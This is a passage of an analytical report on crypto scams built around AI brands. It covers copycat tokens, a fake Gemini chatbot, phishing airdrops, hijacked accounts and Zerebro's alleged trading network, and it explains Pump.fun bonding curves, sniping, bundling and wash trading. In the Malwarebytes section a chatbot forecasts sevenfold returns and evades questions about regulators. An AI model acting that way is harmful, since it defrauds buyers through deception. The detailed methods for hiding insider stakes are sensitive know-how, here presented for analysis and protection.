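5. People who have just read about Heron search for it, find the page and buy. Their visits and purchases can push the coin up the site's list of trending tokens, where more people see it.

The blockchain's computers check signatures and balances, not token names. A launchpad is an ordinary website, so its owners could block the word "OpenAI", but a simple filter would miss misspellings such as "Claud", and staff could not check every name by hand. The Defiant's *Base AI Agent Ecosystem Surges as AI Social Platform Moltbook Goes Viral* reports that users of one launchpad, Clanker, created 21,870 tokens on 2 February 2026, about one every four seconds.

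Launchpads also have little reason to turn away fakes. DSHR's Blog (2026) explains that one launchpad, Bags, collects fees whenever people trade a coin, so a popular fake earns it money. And if one launchpad turns a creator away, he can use another or publish the coin's program himself.

### Copied names

In early 2023, about 175 tokens with ChatGPT in their branding were trading on decentralised exchanges, where anyone can list a token, according to Forkast's *Crypto scammers seize on AI frenzy as fraudulent ChatGPT tokens flood markets*. Microsoft had just added OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine, and coins called BingChatGPT soon followed.

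Forkast wrote that the security firm PeckShield had identified dozens of BingChatGPT tokens that appeared to be honeypots, tokens with very high sales taxes or pump and dumps. A honeypot is a token whose program lets people buy but not sell, which makes its price chart look good. A sales tax takes a share of what the seller receives. AMBCrypto's *New BingChatGPT tokens being used for honeypot schemes, reveals Peckshield* (2023) reproduces PeckShield's alert, which was narrower. PeckShield had found dozens of new tokens, but only three apparent honeypots and two with a high sales tax. Two of the tokens had already fallen by more than 99%.

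The alert also described a single account that had created dozens of tokens for pump-and-dump schemes. Launching a coin is so cheap that a person can try dozens of names and profit if one catches on.

The method had hardly changed by 2026. Sandmark's *Claude, What Is 'Claud'?* (2026) examined coins on Base, a blockchain that the exchange Coinbase built on top of Ethereum, including one called Claud and two separate ones called OpenAI. Their prices rose sharply on very little trading and then crashed, and for two of the tokens that Sandmark mapped, one wallet held exactly 80% of the supply. Sandmark notes that these patterns don't prove wrongdoing or that the same people were behind the coins. The three addresses it lists all end in b07, which suggests a shared launch tool, but many unrelated people can use the same tool.

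The coins linked to the real companies' websites or social media and displayed the results of automated security checks, which made them look more official than they were. These checks test how a token's program works, such as whether holders can sell, but not who made it, so a token with a false name can pass. Anyone can link to OpenAI's website, so a link doesn't show that OpenAI made the coin either. A buyer can check whether the company's own site links to the coin.

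CoinMarketCap, which showed the coins on its trending lists, told Sandmark that it automatically indexes more than 50 million tokens and that most are unverified. Some of the coins' pages carried a warning that the token was unverified, next to the reassuring security results.

### A presale with its own Gemini

The OpenAI and Claud coins existed, and a buyer who acted quickly could have resold them. In February 2026 the security company Malwarebytes found a website that offered buyers only a number on a screen. Malwarebytes' *Scammers use fake “Gemini” AI chatbot to sell fake “Google Coin”* (2026) describes a "presale" of a coin that Google had not issued, on a site that copied Google's logo and design. A chatbot with the sparkle icon of Gemini, Google's AI model, introduced itself as "your AI assistant for the Google Coin platform".

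When the researchers asked whether 100 coins would make them rich, the bot predicted that $395 would turn into $2,755, because the coins cost $3.95 each and would list at $27.55. According to the site, more than 9.9 million coins had been sold, the sale was in the last of five stages, and the listing was days away. The site offered a 5% bonus on 100 coins, rising to 30% on 100,000, a purchase of $395,000. Buyers had to pay in bitcoin and couldn't get it back.

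The researchers then asked the questions a careful buyer would ask. The bot would not give a registered company, regulator, licence number or auditor. It would not acknowledge that the project might be a scam, repeated phrases like "military-grade encryption" and referred harder questions to an unnamed "manager", probably a human salesman.

This is fraud by any ordinary definition, and most of its methods are old. The chatbot adds capacity, since it can answer hundreds of visitors at once in the same polished tone, more than a salesman on a messaging app could handle. Malwarebytes thinks the chatbot may be the most effective part of the operation. That is plausible, but the firm doesn't report how many visitors paid, and it sells software that blocks such sites. The forecast alone should have deterred buyers, because nobody can know what an unlisted coin will sell for.

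### False giveaways

An airdrop is a free distribution of tokens, usually to people who have used a product. Real ones have made some people a lot of money, which is why fake ones work. Tenable's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT and GPT-4 Used as Lure in Phishing Email, Twitter Scams* dates one such campaign to 15 March 2023, a day after OpenAI released GPT-4. Thieves sent crypto users emails and tweets about an invented OpenAI token, with links to sites designed to steal their crypto.

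A more targeted version appeared in 2026 around OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that became very popular early that year. OX Security's *OpenClaw Developers Targeted in Crypto-Wallet Phishing Attack* describes how the attackers created GitHub accounts, waited about a week, then posted messages that tagged dozens of developers. The messages thanked the developers for their contributions and said each had won $5,000 worth of CLAW tokens. OX Security suspects that the attackers picked people who had starred OpenClaw's code, which is public information, to make the offer seem plausible.

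The link led to a near-perfect copy of OpenClaw's website with an added button for connecting a crypto wallet. Connecting a wallet normally reveals only its address and balance. To take the money, a site has to get the owner to approve a transaction or a standing permission to spend. The fake site's code recorded whether each visitor approved or declined, and it had a function called "nuke" that deleted its traces from the browser.

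The account behind the messages disappeared within hours, and OX Security knew of no confirmed victims. The campaign shows how convincing these offers can be, but it isn't evidence that they often succeed against programmers.

### Stolen accounts

The standard advice for avoiding these coins is to check the company's official channels, but this fails when thieves control one of them. On 23 September 2024, OpenAI's press account on X announced a token that had nothing to do with OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI News Account on X Compromised, Sends Crypto Posts* (2024) reports that the posts appeared at around 7 pm in New York and that some users could still see them an hour later.

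OpenAI had reason to expect the takeover of its press account. Thieves had briefly taken over the account of its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, in June 2023, and that of its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, a year later. The day before the press account was taken over, the researcher Jason Wei's account had advertised a token called $OPENAI. On the morning of the takeover, a member of the security staff had warned employees about such attacks and sent them a guide to preventing them.

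The posts led to a page with a button marked "CLAIM $OPENAI" that asked visitors to connect their wallets. heise online's *Again* reports that the account had just over 54,000 followers and that nobody knew how many people had fallen for the scam. Readers could still have protected themselves by checking OpenAI's website for the same news, since someone who steals the password to one account rarely has access to the company's website as well.

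### Coins that pay the developer

Unlike the schemes described so far, coins on Bags can involve the real company or developer. Goedecke explains in *Crypto grifters are recruiting open-source AI developers* that a coin's creator can nominate any account on X to receive a share of the coin's trading fees, even if the account's owner hasn't agreed or doesn't know. Once the fees have built up, the creator or another trader writes to tell the owner that fans have raised money for him and that he can collect it.

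In January 2026 a stranger created a coin called GAS and directed fees to Steve Yegge, a well-known software engineer who had released Gas Town, a free program for running many AI coding agents together. The fees had reached $238,000 by the time Goedecke wrote. Yegge said he wouldn't have taken the offer seriously if Geoffrey Huntley had not already accepted one. Huntley had popularised the "Ralph Wiggum loop", a way of restarting a coding agent whenever it stops, and his coin was called RALPH.

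Neither coin does anything in the software. Anyone can run Gas Town without GAS, and buying GAS unlocks no features. The coins can pay open-source developers, who often earn little from popular programs, without requiring them to give an investor a share of the business. But they are an inefficient way to support anyone. If the developer receives 1% of each trade, a fan who buys $100 of the coin gives him $1, and the other $99 goes to whoever sold it. At that rate, Yegge's $238,000 would require $23.8 million of trading.

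Goedecke argues that most of the profit goes to insiders who buy early and then sell to the developer's admirers, and he calls the arrangement largely predatory. Some readers of his post saw the developers as victims and others saw them as perpetrators, but he thinks it depends on the case.

#### Taking the money

Yegge tried to accept the fees without recommending the coin. According to Crypto Valley Journal, he wrote that he was "not endorsing buying crypto" but was very happy to see others buy it. Traders could reasonably have taken this as a recommendation. yyctrader's *GAS Tanks 90% After AI Dev ‘Steps Back’* describes the post in which he thanked the buyers as an endorsement. The coin reached a market capitalisation of $60 million on 15 January, the day the post went viral. The Defiant's *Bags Launchpad Activity Surges After GAS Token Soars 700%* (2026) reports that the Bags launchpad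 also gained, reaching $293 million of trading in a day and a third of the launchpad market.

Four days later Yegge distanced himself from GAS, complaining of unsustainable expectations, and the coin was worth $1.1 million, 98% below its peak. His withdrawal may not have caused most of that loss. If the 90% in the headline refers to the fall after his second post, the coin was worth about $11 million before that post and had already lost more than four fifths of its peak value.

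Huntley, who called himself a "walking, talking, financial instrument", went further than Yegge. He received 99% of the fees from RALPH and spent them on more RALPH to thank early buyers and add money to the pool. This is more generous than keeping the cash, but it also supports the price and increases his stake in a coin that people buy because of him.

#### Refusing it

A developer's refusal to back a coin can't stop people from trading it, and it doesn't affect the next coin with a similar name. Traders launched a coin based on Peter Steinberger's AI agent OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot, without his involvement. Protos' *Clawdbot creator Peter Steinberger* quotes his reply, "I will never do a coin", and reports that he called any project claiming his involvement a scam. By then the coin, which was on the Solana blockchain, had lost 96% of its value in a day. Another coin called CLAWD did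 much better that same week. Austin Griffith of the Ethereum Foundation had launched it on Base with his own AI agent, and The Defiant's *Base AI Agent Deployers Rally as CLAWD Surges* puts its peak at $40 million.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, Steinberger says that strangers entered his project's chat server every half hour to promote coins, and that he received so many messages on X that he could barely find the real ones. The promoters urged him to "claim the fees" and said this would help the project. He called it the worst online harassment he had experienced.

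If a developer takes the fees, people will treat his name as a recommendation, and some of them will lose money. Refusing doesn't stop the coin from trading, and he still gets harassed but doesn't receive the $238,000. Refusing still seems better, because it gives later buyers a true statement that they can find, whereas every acceptance makes the next offer look more respectable, as Huntley's did to Yegge. Donating the fees would be kinder than keeping them, but the promoters could then advertise the coin as charity.

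### What the companies have said

In February 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek said that it had not issued any cryptocurrency and that all accounts except the official ones it listed were fake, according to The Standard's *Be wary of DeepSeek's fake accounts and scams says the AI startup* (2025). The security firm Qi An Xin had found 2,650 websites imitating DeepSeek in about two months, as well as coins marketed as backed by DeepSeek.

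The American companies' warnings have been more about shares. In July 2025 the broker Robinhood launched tokens linked to OpenAI. *OpenAI Slams Robinhood's Crypto Token Launch* (Ticong, 2025) reports that OpenAI denied any involvement and warned that the tokens were not legitimate equity. In February 2026, when its shares were not yet on the stock market, Anthropic (2026) published a notice that any sale of its stock without board approval was void. The notice covered "tokenized securities", tokens that supposedly represent shares.

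One such token, ANTHROPIC, had 3,679 holders and a market capitalisation of $9.24 million that May, according to Sandmark's *Anthropic Warns Tokenized Stocks Are Void amid Booming Trade in Pre-IPO Tokens*. At the time, Anthropic's notice warned that anyone selling such products to the public was probably either committing fraud or offering something that might be worthless. A later version dropped the reference to fraud from that sentence.

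A meme coin called Claud isn't marketed as a share in anything, so a warning about stock doesn't clearly cover it. A permanent page saying "we have no coin" would cost a company almost nothing and would let a buyer check in a minute whether the company issued the coin. The page wouldn't help people who buy without checking, or those who know the coin is fake and hope to sell it to somebody who doesn't.

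### Whom a trademark owner can reach

An AI company could also take legal action over the coins themselves. Sandmark points out that the OpenAI coins use the company's exact name, which could make them a trademark infringement or a false claim of endorsement. "Claud" is one letter short of Anthropic's Claude, so that case is a little less simple. The larger difficulty is finding somebody to sue, because the creator may be known only by a wallet address and could be in any country.

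There is also no obvious company to take the coin down. A spokesperson for Base told Sandmark that it is "open and permissionless", that anyone can create tokens there without approval and that neither Base nor Coinbase endorses them. Coinbase reviews the coins it lists on its own exchange, but these had never been listed there. Even a court order against the creator would not erase a token from the blockchain. It is more useful for a trademark owner to ask price sites, social networks and web hosts to remove the pages that bring in buyers. CoinMarketCap says it investigates reported tokens and adds warning banners, but if a coin lasts only a few days, buyers may already have lost their money by then.

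Trademark claims work much better against people who use their real names. Andreessen Horowitz got ai16z to change its name, and Anthropic got Steinberger to rename his project, "Clawdbot". Anthropic's complaint was reasonable, since the name sounded just like Claude. An employee sent him a friendly email, he asked for two days, and the project became Moltbot and then OpenClaw. But the change also helped the coin promoters. Steinberger had to release his old account name on X before he could move it to a spare account, and somebody took it in the five seconds between two clicks. The account was soon used to advertise new tokens and spread malware.

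For the second name change, he worked in secret, invented decoy names and paid $10,000 for a business account on X to claim the OpenClaw name. He also had to hand his old web domains to Anthropic and could not redirect visitors to the new site. He worried that people searching for the old name would end up on malware sites.

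## How insiders get cheap supply at launch

The creator of any coin knows about its launch before anyone else. This is valuable on a launchpad, where each purchase raises the price, so the first tokens are the cheapest. The creator can buy first and spread the purchases over several wallets so that they seem to come from different people.

### The price formula on Pump.fun

Pump.fun, the launchpad on the Solana blockchain where GOAT and Zerebro started, makes a billion tokens for each new coin. It sells 793.1 million of them through a bonding curve and holds back the other 206.9 million. Buyers pay in SOL, Solana's own currency.

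The program keeps a SOL reserve x and a token reserve y, and holds their product, k = xy, constant, as an ordinary liquidity pool does. When a buyer pays s, the SOL reserve grows to x + s, so the token reserve has to shrink to k/(x + s). The buyer receives the difference:

tokens received = y − k/(x + s) = ys/(x + s)

Dividing s by this amount gives an average price of (x + s)/y. For a tiny purchase, that is close to x/y, the current price. A bigger buyer pays more per token because the purchase itself raises the price.

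A new coin has no SOL behind it, and with x at zero the formula would give a price of zero. Pump.fun therefore starts the calculation with imaginary reserves. Documentation from Mobula, a crypto data provider, gives them as 30 SOL and 1.073 billion tokens, which makes k 32.19 billion. *Decompose Market Manipulation Strategies* (Ding, Luo and Xu) gives a token reserve 191 tokens higher, which makes no practical difference. Nobody deposited the 30 SOL, so sellers can only take out what buyers have paid in.

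| SOL paid in | Tokens sold | Price of a million tokens | Multiple of starting price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.028 SOL | 1 |
| 5 | 153.3 million | 0.038 SOL | 1.4 |
| 20 | 429.2 million | 0.078 SOL | 2.8 |
| 60 | 715.3 million | 0.252 SOL | 9 |
| 85 | 793.1 million | 0.411 SOL | 14.7 |

The first 5 SOL buy 153.3 million tokens, while the last 5 buy only 12.7 million.

Once buyers have taken all 793.1 million tokens, the coin "graduates", meaning Pump.fun moves it to an ordinary liquidity pool on an exchange. Under the rules Ding and colleagues describe, Pump.fun kept 6 of the 85 SOL as a fee and put the other 79 into the pool with the 206.9 million tokens it had held back. The fee lowered the price of a million tokens to 0.382 SOL, 7% less than a moment earlier. Ding and colleagues say these numbers keep the price constant at the move, but that is true only before the fee.

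Gafarov (2026), in *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad*, recorded every launch on Pump.fun over 88.3 hours in late September 2026. Only about 3% of the coins with complete records graduated, and 53% never had more than 1 SOL in their bonding curve.

Suppose a creator buys first, for 5 SOL, and sells everything just before graduation. The token reserve rises from 279.9 million to 433.2 million, so the SOL reserve falls from 115 to 74.3, and the creator receives 40.7 SOL. The other buyers paid 80 SOL, but only 44.3 SOL is left in the curve for them. They have lost 35.7 SOL between them, which is exactly what the creator gained. (Pump.fun also charges 1% on every trade, so as a group the traders lose money.)

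### Zerebro's first transaction

The *Complaint for Damages* against Zerebro's founders, Jeffy Yu and Agustín Cortes, disputes what their products could do and also traces the token from wallet to wallet. At 05:55:11 UTC on 25 October 2024, a wallet created the token and bought 153,285,714.29 units in the same transaction, leaving 919,714,285.71 in the token reserve. The product of the token and SOL reserves stays at 32.19 billion, so the SOL reserve had risen from 30 to 35 and the purchase cost 5 SOL before the fee. The number of tokens bought matches a 5 SOL purchase to a hundredth of a token, which is good evidence that the round starting values are correct.

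SOL had traded above $175 the day before, according to *Solana soars 19% thanks to an AI memecoin frenzy* (McGrath, 2024). At that price, 15.3% of ZEREBRO's maximum supply cost about $880, including the fee.

The same wallet bought 170,585,663 tokens from the curve in total, or 17% of the supply. The other 17.3 million would have cost about 0.7 SOL if the wallet bought them immediately, and at most about 6.7 SOL if it bought them just before graduation. So the whole stake cost roughly $1,000 to $2,100. According to the complaint, the stake was worth tens of millions of dollars at the peak and its cost was "effectively zero". That is a fair description of the scale, though the wallet did pay the price on the curve.

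Creators commonly buy first. Gafarov found such a purchase in 95% of launches with complete records. Founders of ordinary companies also tend to own far more than 17%. The important questions are whether buyers knew about the stake and what its owners did with it.

### The alleged trading network

The blockchain shows the transfers, but it doesn't show who controlled the wallets. The complaint alleges that Yu and Cortes did, and that they moved most of the tokens into four wallets:

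| Wallet | Tokens received | Date in 2024 | Alleged role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 million | 28 October | Supplied tokens to pools on the exchange Raydium |
| 2 | 20 million | 28 October | Appeared on Pump.fun as the coin's creator |
| 3 | 70 million | 28 October | Fed a network of smaller trading wallets |
| 4 | 19.6 million | 26 November | Passed tokens between the other wallets |

These transfers add up to 129.6 million tokens, which leaves 41 million of the original purchases outside the four wallets.

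Pump.fun labels the creator's wallet, so buyers can see how much the creator holds. According to the complaint, the founders used wallet 2 to enter the coin's details, and it had bought only 1.06 million tokens, about 0.1% of the supply. Anyone who checked only the labelled creator would have missed the much larger stake. But Pump.fun also lists the largest holders, so buyers could have seen that one wallet held at least 15% for the first three days, even if they couldn't tell whose it was. Wallet 3's 7% also stood out, since the largest independent holders had about 20 million tokens each, or about 2%.

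The later transfers would have been much harder to follow. On 25 November, wallet 3 sent 230,000 tokens through a chain of four wallets, with the last three transfers taking about three minutes. The final wallet then split the tokens among ten others in a single transaction, sending each exactly 22,991. The complaint alleges that all ten traded rapidly on Raydium, that each made about $200,000, and that they sent the proceeds to one wallet by 6 December. One person or program probably controlled the split, since ten strangers would be unlikely to receive the same unusual number of tokens at the same moment.

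The $200,000 profit is harder to explain. If the 170.6 million tokens were worth "tens of millions" of dollars at the peak, meaning less than $100 million, the price never reached 59 cents, and selling 22,991 tokens could not have brought in more than about $13,500. The wallets must have made most of the money by trading or received more tokens from elsewhere, or somebody must have counted their gross receipts as profit.

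According to the complaint, this was undisclosed market making. A market maker continually offers to buy and sell so that other people can trade, and many honest projects pay for one. The alleged deception was that buyers thought the trading reflected independent demand when the founders were on the other side of the trades.

#### The estimated proceeds

The complaint traces more than $12 million from the network to exchanges and to services that move crypto between blockchains. It puts the total at about $50 million and calls this conservative. The remaining $38 million, roughly, is much less certain because it is based on smaller transfers, repeated trading and wallets that the investigators could see only in part. Even the $12 million counts transfers, not profit, since some of the money may have been the traders' own.

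The evidence about who received the money is mixed. The complaint says Cortes publicly identified one wallet as the development team's, and that wallet 2 sent it tokens worth about $450,000 in April 2025, which would be a direct link to the project. The complaint calls the wallet that collected the proceeds "Agustin Offboarding Wallet 3", but that name is much weaker evidence, because such names usually come from whoever is doing the tracing. The complaint also says separate routes ended at the same exchange accounts, but its examples went to two different exchanges, about $2 million to Coinbase and $2.2 million to Kraken. Both normally check their customers' identities, so their records could settle much of the dispute.

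According to the complaint, Yu first said that some of the wallets belonged to hackers, then said that Cortes had used other wallets and offered to testify about it. The plaintiff alleges that both men controlled the whole network. No ruling has been reported on any of the complaint's allegations.

ABA Journal's *Crypto founder who allegedly staged his death* reports an allegation that Yu faked his own suicide as the project collapsed. According to the complaint, a memorial token also appeared during the episode and briefly reached a market capitalisation of about $100 million. If true, this badly damages Yu's credibility, but it doesn't show who held the keys to the ten trading wallets.

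### Snipers and secretly funded wallets

Sniping means buying a coin in the first seconds after its launch, usually with a program. In *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) count a purchase in the first five blocks after launch as sniping. That is about two seconds, since Solana produces a new block of transactions about every 0.4 seconds. A sniper may have no connection to the coin's creator and just be using fast software.

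A purchase in the same block as a coin's launch is more suspicious than a later one. Some blockchains have a public queue of pending transactions, where a fast outsider could spot a new coin before it launches. Solana doesn't, so someone who buys in the launch block probably knew about the launch in advance.

Buyers may stay away if they see that the creator holds a third of the supply. To hide this, the creator sends SOL to several new wallets, launches the coin and has all the wallets buy at once. Researchers call this a bundle. The holder list then shows several medium-sized owners instead of one large one. A creator can also spread the purchases over many blocks, which is harder to detect but gives strangers a chance to buy the cheap tokens in between.

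Luo and colleagues found bundles in about a quarter of 6,000 coins, and snipers in many more. That share may not apply to Pump.fun as a whole, because the sample may not have been random. A study by Ding and colleagues, which shares two authors with Luo's and also used 6,000 coins, selected equal numbers of coins that nobody wanted, coins that failed later and coins that graduated. Luo and colleagues also count any purchase in the creation block by a wallet other than the creator's as a bundle, so their method can't distinguish a second wallet controlled by the creator from the wallet of a friend the creator tipped off.

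Cheap supply does seem to be profitable. Ding and colleagues estimate that creators made an average of $104 per coin without hidden wallets and $161 more with them. Creators made about $54 less when snipers were present, which is consistent with both competing for the same cheap tokens. Among traders whose profits were too consistent to be luck, 19.2% were creators and 16.0% were snipers, compared with about 1% each among consistent losers. These are correlations, and creators who set up hidden wallets may also be better at promoting coins. The average profits are small, and most creators on Pump.fun make far less than the tens of millions alleged in the Zerebro case.

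#### Following the money from creator to sniper

In *Exit Liquidity Machines*, Pine Analytics counted a purchase in the creation block only if the buyer's wallet and the creator's had sent SOL directly to each other before the launch. Over about a month, it found more than 15,000 launches with such purchases, involving over 10,400 creators and 4,600 sniper wallets. The snipers made more than 15,000 SOL after costs, or roughly 1 SOL per launch, and 87% of their trades were profitable.

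These launches were about 1.75% of the total, although for more than half of all coins, wallets other than the creator's bought in the block that created the coin. The true share of funded sniping could be much higher, because Pine Analytics looked only for direct transfers. In one case it describes, the money passed through five to seven intermediate wallets before reaching the snipers, and the test missed most of the chain. However, a transfer between two wallets doesn't prove that one person owns both.

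Pine Analytics also reads too much into the time of day. The snipers it studied were most active during American working hours, which it takes as a sign of deliberate, centralised operation. But Gafarov's data show that launches also follow a strong daily rhythm, so snipers would have busy and quiet hours even if they chose coins at random.

### Groups that buy early again and again

A single suspicious purchase is hard to interpret, so Gafarov looked for wallets that kept appearing together. The study covers 200,443 launches, 15.9 million trades on the curve and 51 million transfers of SOL. It links two wallets if they repeatedly buy the same new coins at nearly the same time or show other signs of coordination, such as a shared source of money, jointly signed transactions or sales proceeds sent to the same address. It doesn't use very busy wallets to link others, because they may belong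 to exchanges that serve thousands of unrelated people.

This produced 23,710 groups, but 43% consist of a single wallet, typically belonging to someone who launches coin after coin. The links between the rest help predict what wallets buy. Pairs connected by evidence other than trading bought the same coins again in the second half of the period 27% of the time, compared with 0.6% for equally active random pairs. But counting how often two wallets had bought together before predicted their future behaviour just as well as the more elaborate method.

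In coins that attracted at least two known group members, the members first bought about 11 seconds after launch, 4 seconds before other early buyers. Together they took out 0.21 SOL more per coin than they put in, while similar early buyers outside the groups gained 0.04 SOL. People who bought after the first minute put in 2.34 SOL more than they took out. Many of them still held tokens, but counting what each could have got if no one else sold reduces the shortfall only to 2.16 SOL. The identified groups received less than a tenth of the late buyers' money. Most of it went to other early buyers, creators and fees.

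#### Fast outsiders

The largest team that Gafarov studied closely had 126 wallets and bought into about 95 new coins an hour, or 5% of all launches. Its first member typically bought two seconds after the launch. More than half of the coins it bought reached 20 SOL, compared with 21% of similar coins that no large team had bought.

Gafarov found no sign that the team worked with the coins' creators, though the operation looks like the work of insiders. Only 0.03% of those creators had exchanged SOL with the team's wallets, about the same share as among creators of coins the team had ignored. The creators could have paid the team in some other way, but the team more likely consisted of fast outsiders who picked promising coins.

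Another group, with 133 wallets, looks much more like insiders. They bought coins from just 217 creators, 6% of whom had exchanged SOL with them. Yet fewer than 1% of the coins they bought reached 20 SOL, so a large, cheap supply doesn't help much if nobody else buys.

Copying the early groups doesn't work either. Gafarov simulated a trader who bought as soon as a group became detectable, and the trader lost money in all 32 combinations of signals, costs and delays. But Luo and colleagues, who used three AI agents to choose which wallets to copy, report an average return of 3% per coin, also in a simulation. Such results depend heavily on what the simulation includes. In one of Gafarov's tests, 1 SOL grew to 1.12 SOL when the simulation ignored how the trader's own purchases changed the pool, and shrank to 0.50 SOL when it included them.

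#### What a group of wallets can't prove

Gafarov calls each group of wallets a hypothesis about coordination and doesn't claim that the wallets have one owner. He also avoids the word "manipulative" because manipulation requires intent, which transactions don't show. Someone who runs 50 wallets may be hiding a large stake from buyers or a good strategy from copycats.

Funding links have the same weakness. In *Retrospective Analysis of Team-Following Trading Profitability in Pump.fun Meme Coins*, Gafarov (2026) used them to find teams in ten separate periods between April 2024 and September 2026, and warns that a shared service can link people who have no other connection. Of 19 teams, nine became recognisable only after they had launched their last coin, so a warning based on this method would have come too late for buyers of those teams' coins.

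The data can also be wrong. In July, Kamat (2026) reported 1,012 persistent rings of early buyers in *Coordinated Sniper Cohorts on Pump.fun*, then withdrew all the paper's numerical results in October. Its purchase records included sales and missed many real purchases. The figure of 1,012 rings is unreliable until a corrected analysis appears.

None of these studies separates AI-branded coins from the others on Pump.fun. The same pricing curve applies to all of them, but the studies' averages may not hold for a heavily promoted AI project. For a case like Zerebro, a court would need evidence that wallet patterns can't provide, such as exchange records, private messages or the founders' statements.

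### Agent tokens priced in the platform's token

Virtuals Protocol, the launchpad that helped start the agent craze, also rewards early buyers, but its agent tokens trade against the platform's own token, VIRTUAL, instead of SOL. Bittensor's subnet tokens trade against TAO in the same way. An agent token's dollar price is therefore the product of two prices:

dollars per agent token = VIRTUAL per agent token × dollars per VIRTUAL

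Suppose an agent's pool holds 10 million agent tokens and 100,000 VIRTUAL, and VIRTUAL costs $1. Each agent token costs 0.01 VIRTUAL, or one cent. If VIRTUAL doubles in price to $2, the agent token costs two cents, even if nobody has bought any and the agent has done nothing.

VIRTUAL's price rose more than 77-fold in the last quarter of 2024. An agent token whose price in VIRTUAL stayed flat would have risen just as much in dollars, and its creator could have presented that rise as the agent's success. A buyer can check for this by looking at the token's price in VIRTUAL.

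The pairing also creates a second group of insiders, the early holders of VIRTUAL. People who want an agent token first have to get VIRTUAL, so each popular launch adds to the demand for it. Early holders can profit from the agents as a group without picking a good one or buying any agent token at launch.

An agent's creator has a little more trouble turning cheap supply into dollars than a creator on Pump.fun, where tokens sell for SOL, which has a large market. Selling agent tokens brings in VIRTUAL, which the creator then has to sell too. A big enough sale lowers the prices of both tokens, and a fall in VIRTUAL lowers the dollar price of every other agent token paired with it.

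## How the price is pumped and the tokens sold

Insiders who got their tokens cheaply make money only by selling them to other people, so a large holder needs many buyers and has to sell before they do. In a pump and dump, the organisers accumulate tokens, promote the coin, fake its trading volume, wait for outsiders to start buying and then sell to them. The stages can overlap, and some schemes skip one.

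### Five stages and their traces

| Stage | Trace on the blockchain | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | New wallets with a shared source of money buy or receive tokens early | A trader who keeps several wallets |
| Promotion | Purchases cluster in the minutes around an announcement | Fans who react quickly |
| Faked volume | The same wallets buy and sell nearly equal amounts | A day trader or a trading bot |
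| Outside buying | Many unrelated wallets buy and few sell, so the pool's reserve grows | A coin that people like |
| Exit | Early wallets sell within a short time, or the pool's owner withdraws the reserves | A holder who takes profits |

Organisers can buy up an old coin that has little or no trading instead of accumulating tokens at a launch. They can also "airdrop" tokens to wallets they control so that the supply looks widely spread.

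Promotion happens mostly on social media, so blockchain data shows at most its timing. Liu Zhou founded MyTrade, a firm that traded clients' coins for them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Liu Zhou* (2024), he offered to plan pumps around a project's good news: "the moment you announce, we do the pump." He said a pump could be over in five to ten minutes. Buyers who see a price jump on news such as the launch of an AI agent may think other traders have judged the news favorably. A researcher running an event study would also mistake the pump for a reaction to the announcement.

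Wash trading, or trading with oneself to make a market look active, is cheap. Buying and selling the same amount in quick succession leaves a pool's reserves almost unchanged, so the organisers pay only the fees. If a pool charges 0.3%, $100,000 of fake volume costs $300, and organisers who supplied the pool's reserves usually get much of that back. The volume moves a coin up the rankings on price sites and can help it meet an exchange's listing requirements.

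The blockchain shows wash trading only if it takes place on a decentralised exchange. A centralised exchange keeps its own records of who owns what, and only deposits and withdrawals reach the blockchain, so outsiders see a volume figure but not which accounts produced it.

Organisers can fake outside buying too. Saitama, a coin with no AI theme, once had a market value of $7.5 billion. *Eighteen Individuals and Entities Charged in International Operation Targeting Widespread Fraud* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts) says Saitama's leaders arranged small purchases from many wallets in 2021. Russell Armand, who later pleaded guilty, allegedly wrote that the aim was to "create an illusion of massive buys and new holders". The leaders also allegedly told the public they weren't selling while selling tokens for tens of millions of dollars in profit.

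#### Who pays for the exit

Suppose a pool holds 200 million tokens and $50,000, and the organisers hold another 200 million tokens. Outsiders then spend $150,000 on tokens from the pool. The pool now has $200,000 and 50 million tokens, so the price has risen sixteenfold, to 0.4 cents, and the organisers' tokens are worth $800,000 on paper.

*Serial Rug-Pull-Like Exits on Pump.fun* (Gafarov, 2026) gives a formula for how much the organisers can actually get. Someone who sells q tokens into a pool that holds y tokens receives their paper value divided by 1 + q/y. Here the divisor is 1 + 200/50, or 5, so the organisers receive $160,000 before fees and the price falls by 96%. If the outsiders then sell everything, they recover only $15,000 of their $150,000. Of the organisers' $160,000, $135,000 came from the outsiders' losses and $25,000 from the pool's original reserve.

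On a price chart, a rug pull that drains the pool may look the same as a large sale, and Gafarov warns that a coin's move to another exchange can look similar. A researcher can distinguish the three from transaction records, but only if those records are complete.

### NexFundAI, the token with the FBI behind it

In 2024 the FBI had a token created for NexFundAI, a fictitious company with a website. The token traded on the decentralised exchange Uniswap, and undercover agents posed as its promoters and asked market makers for help. Only the company's name relates to AI in the Justice Department's account, and the market makers offered services that would have worked for any token.

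Ordinary market making is legal, but the firms in this case offered something else.

#### What the firms were selling

MyTrade's offer is the best documented. On a video call in August 2024, an employee of the exchange LBank recommended MyTrade's software as a way to add $100,000 to $200,000 of trading a day for $500 a month. That is $3 million to $6 million a month, so the subscription cost at most two hundredths of a cent per dollar traded. The exchange also charged trading fees, which probably cost much more.

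Clients chose a daily minimum and maximum on a dashboard, under a heading that called the trades "Self Trade", and the bots traded at random within that range. Zhou explained in September that the bots could buy and sell the same amount in the same second on a centralised exchange. On a decentralised one, they used several wallet addresses to trade against the pool. He listed several uses for the volume:

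- to run a pump and dump
- to persuade an exchange to waive its listing fee
- to draw a continuous price chart for a coin that hardly anyone trades
- to give a new coin some first trades as a benchmark

He would also give advice for another $2,000 a month. He described the ideal buyers as "people you don't know about or don't care about" and said "we have to make them lose money in order to make profit".

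Zhou also said that his competitors CLS Global and Gotbit controlled their clients' pumps without keeping the clients informed, which made it easy for the firms to trade on inside information. This was a sales pitch, but the risk is real, because founders who hire a firm to cheat the public have little protection if the firm cheats them too.

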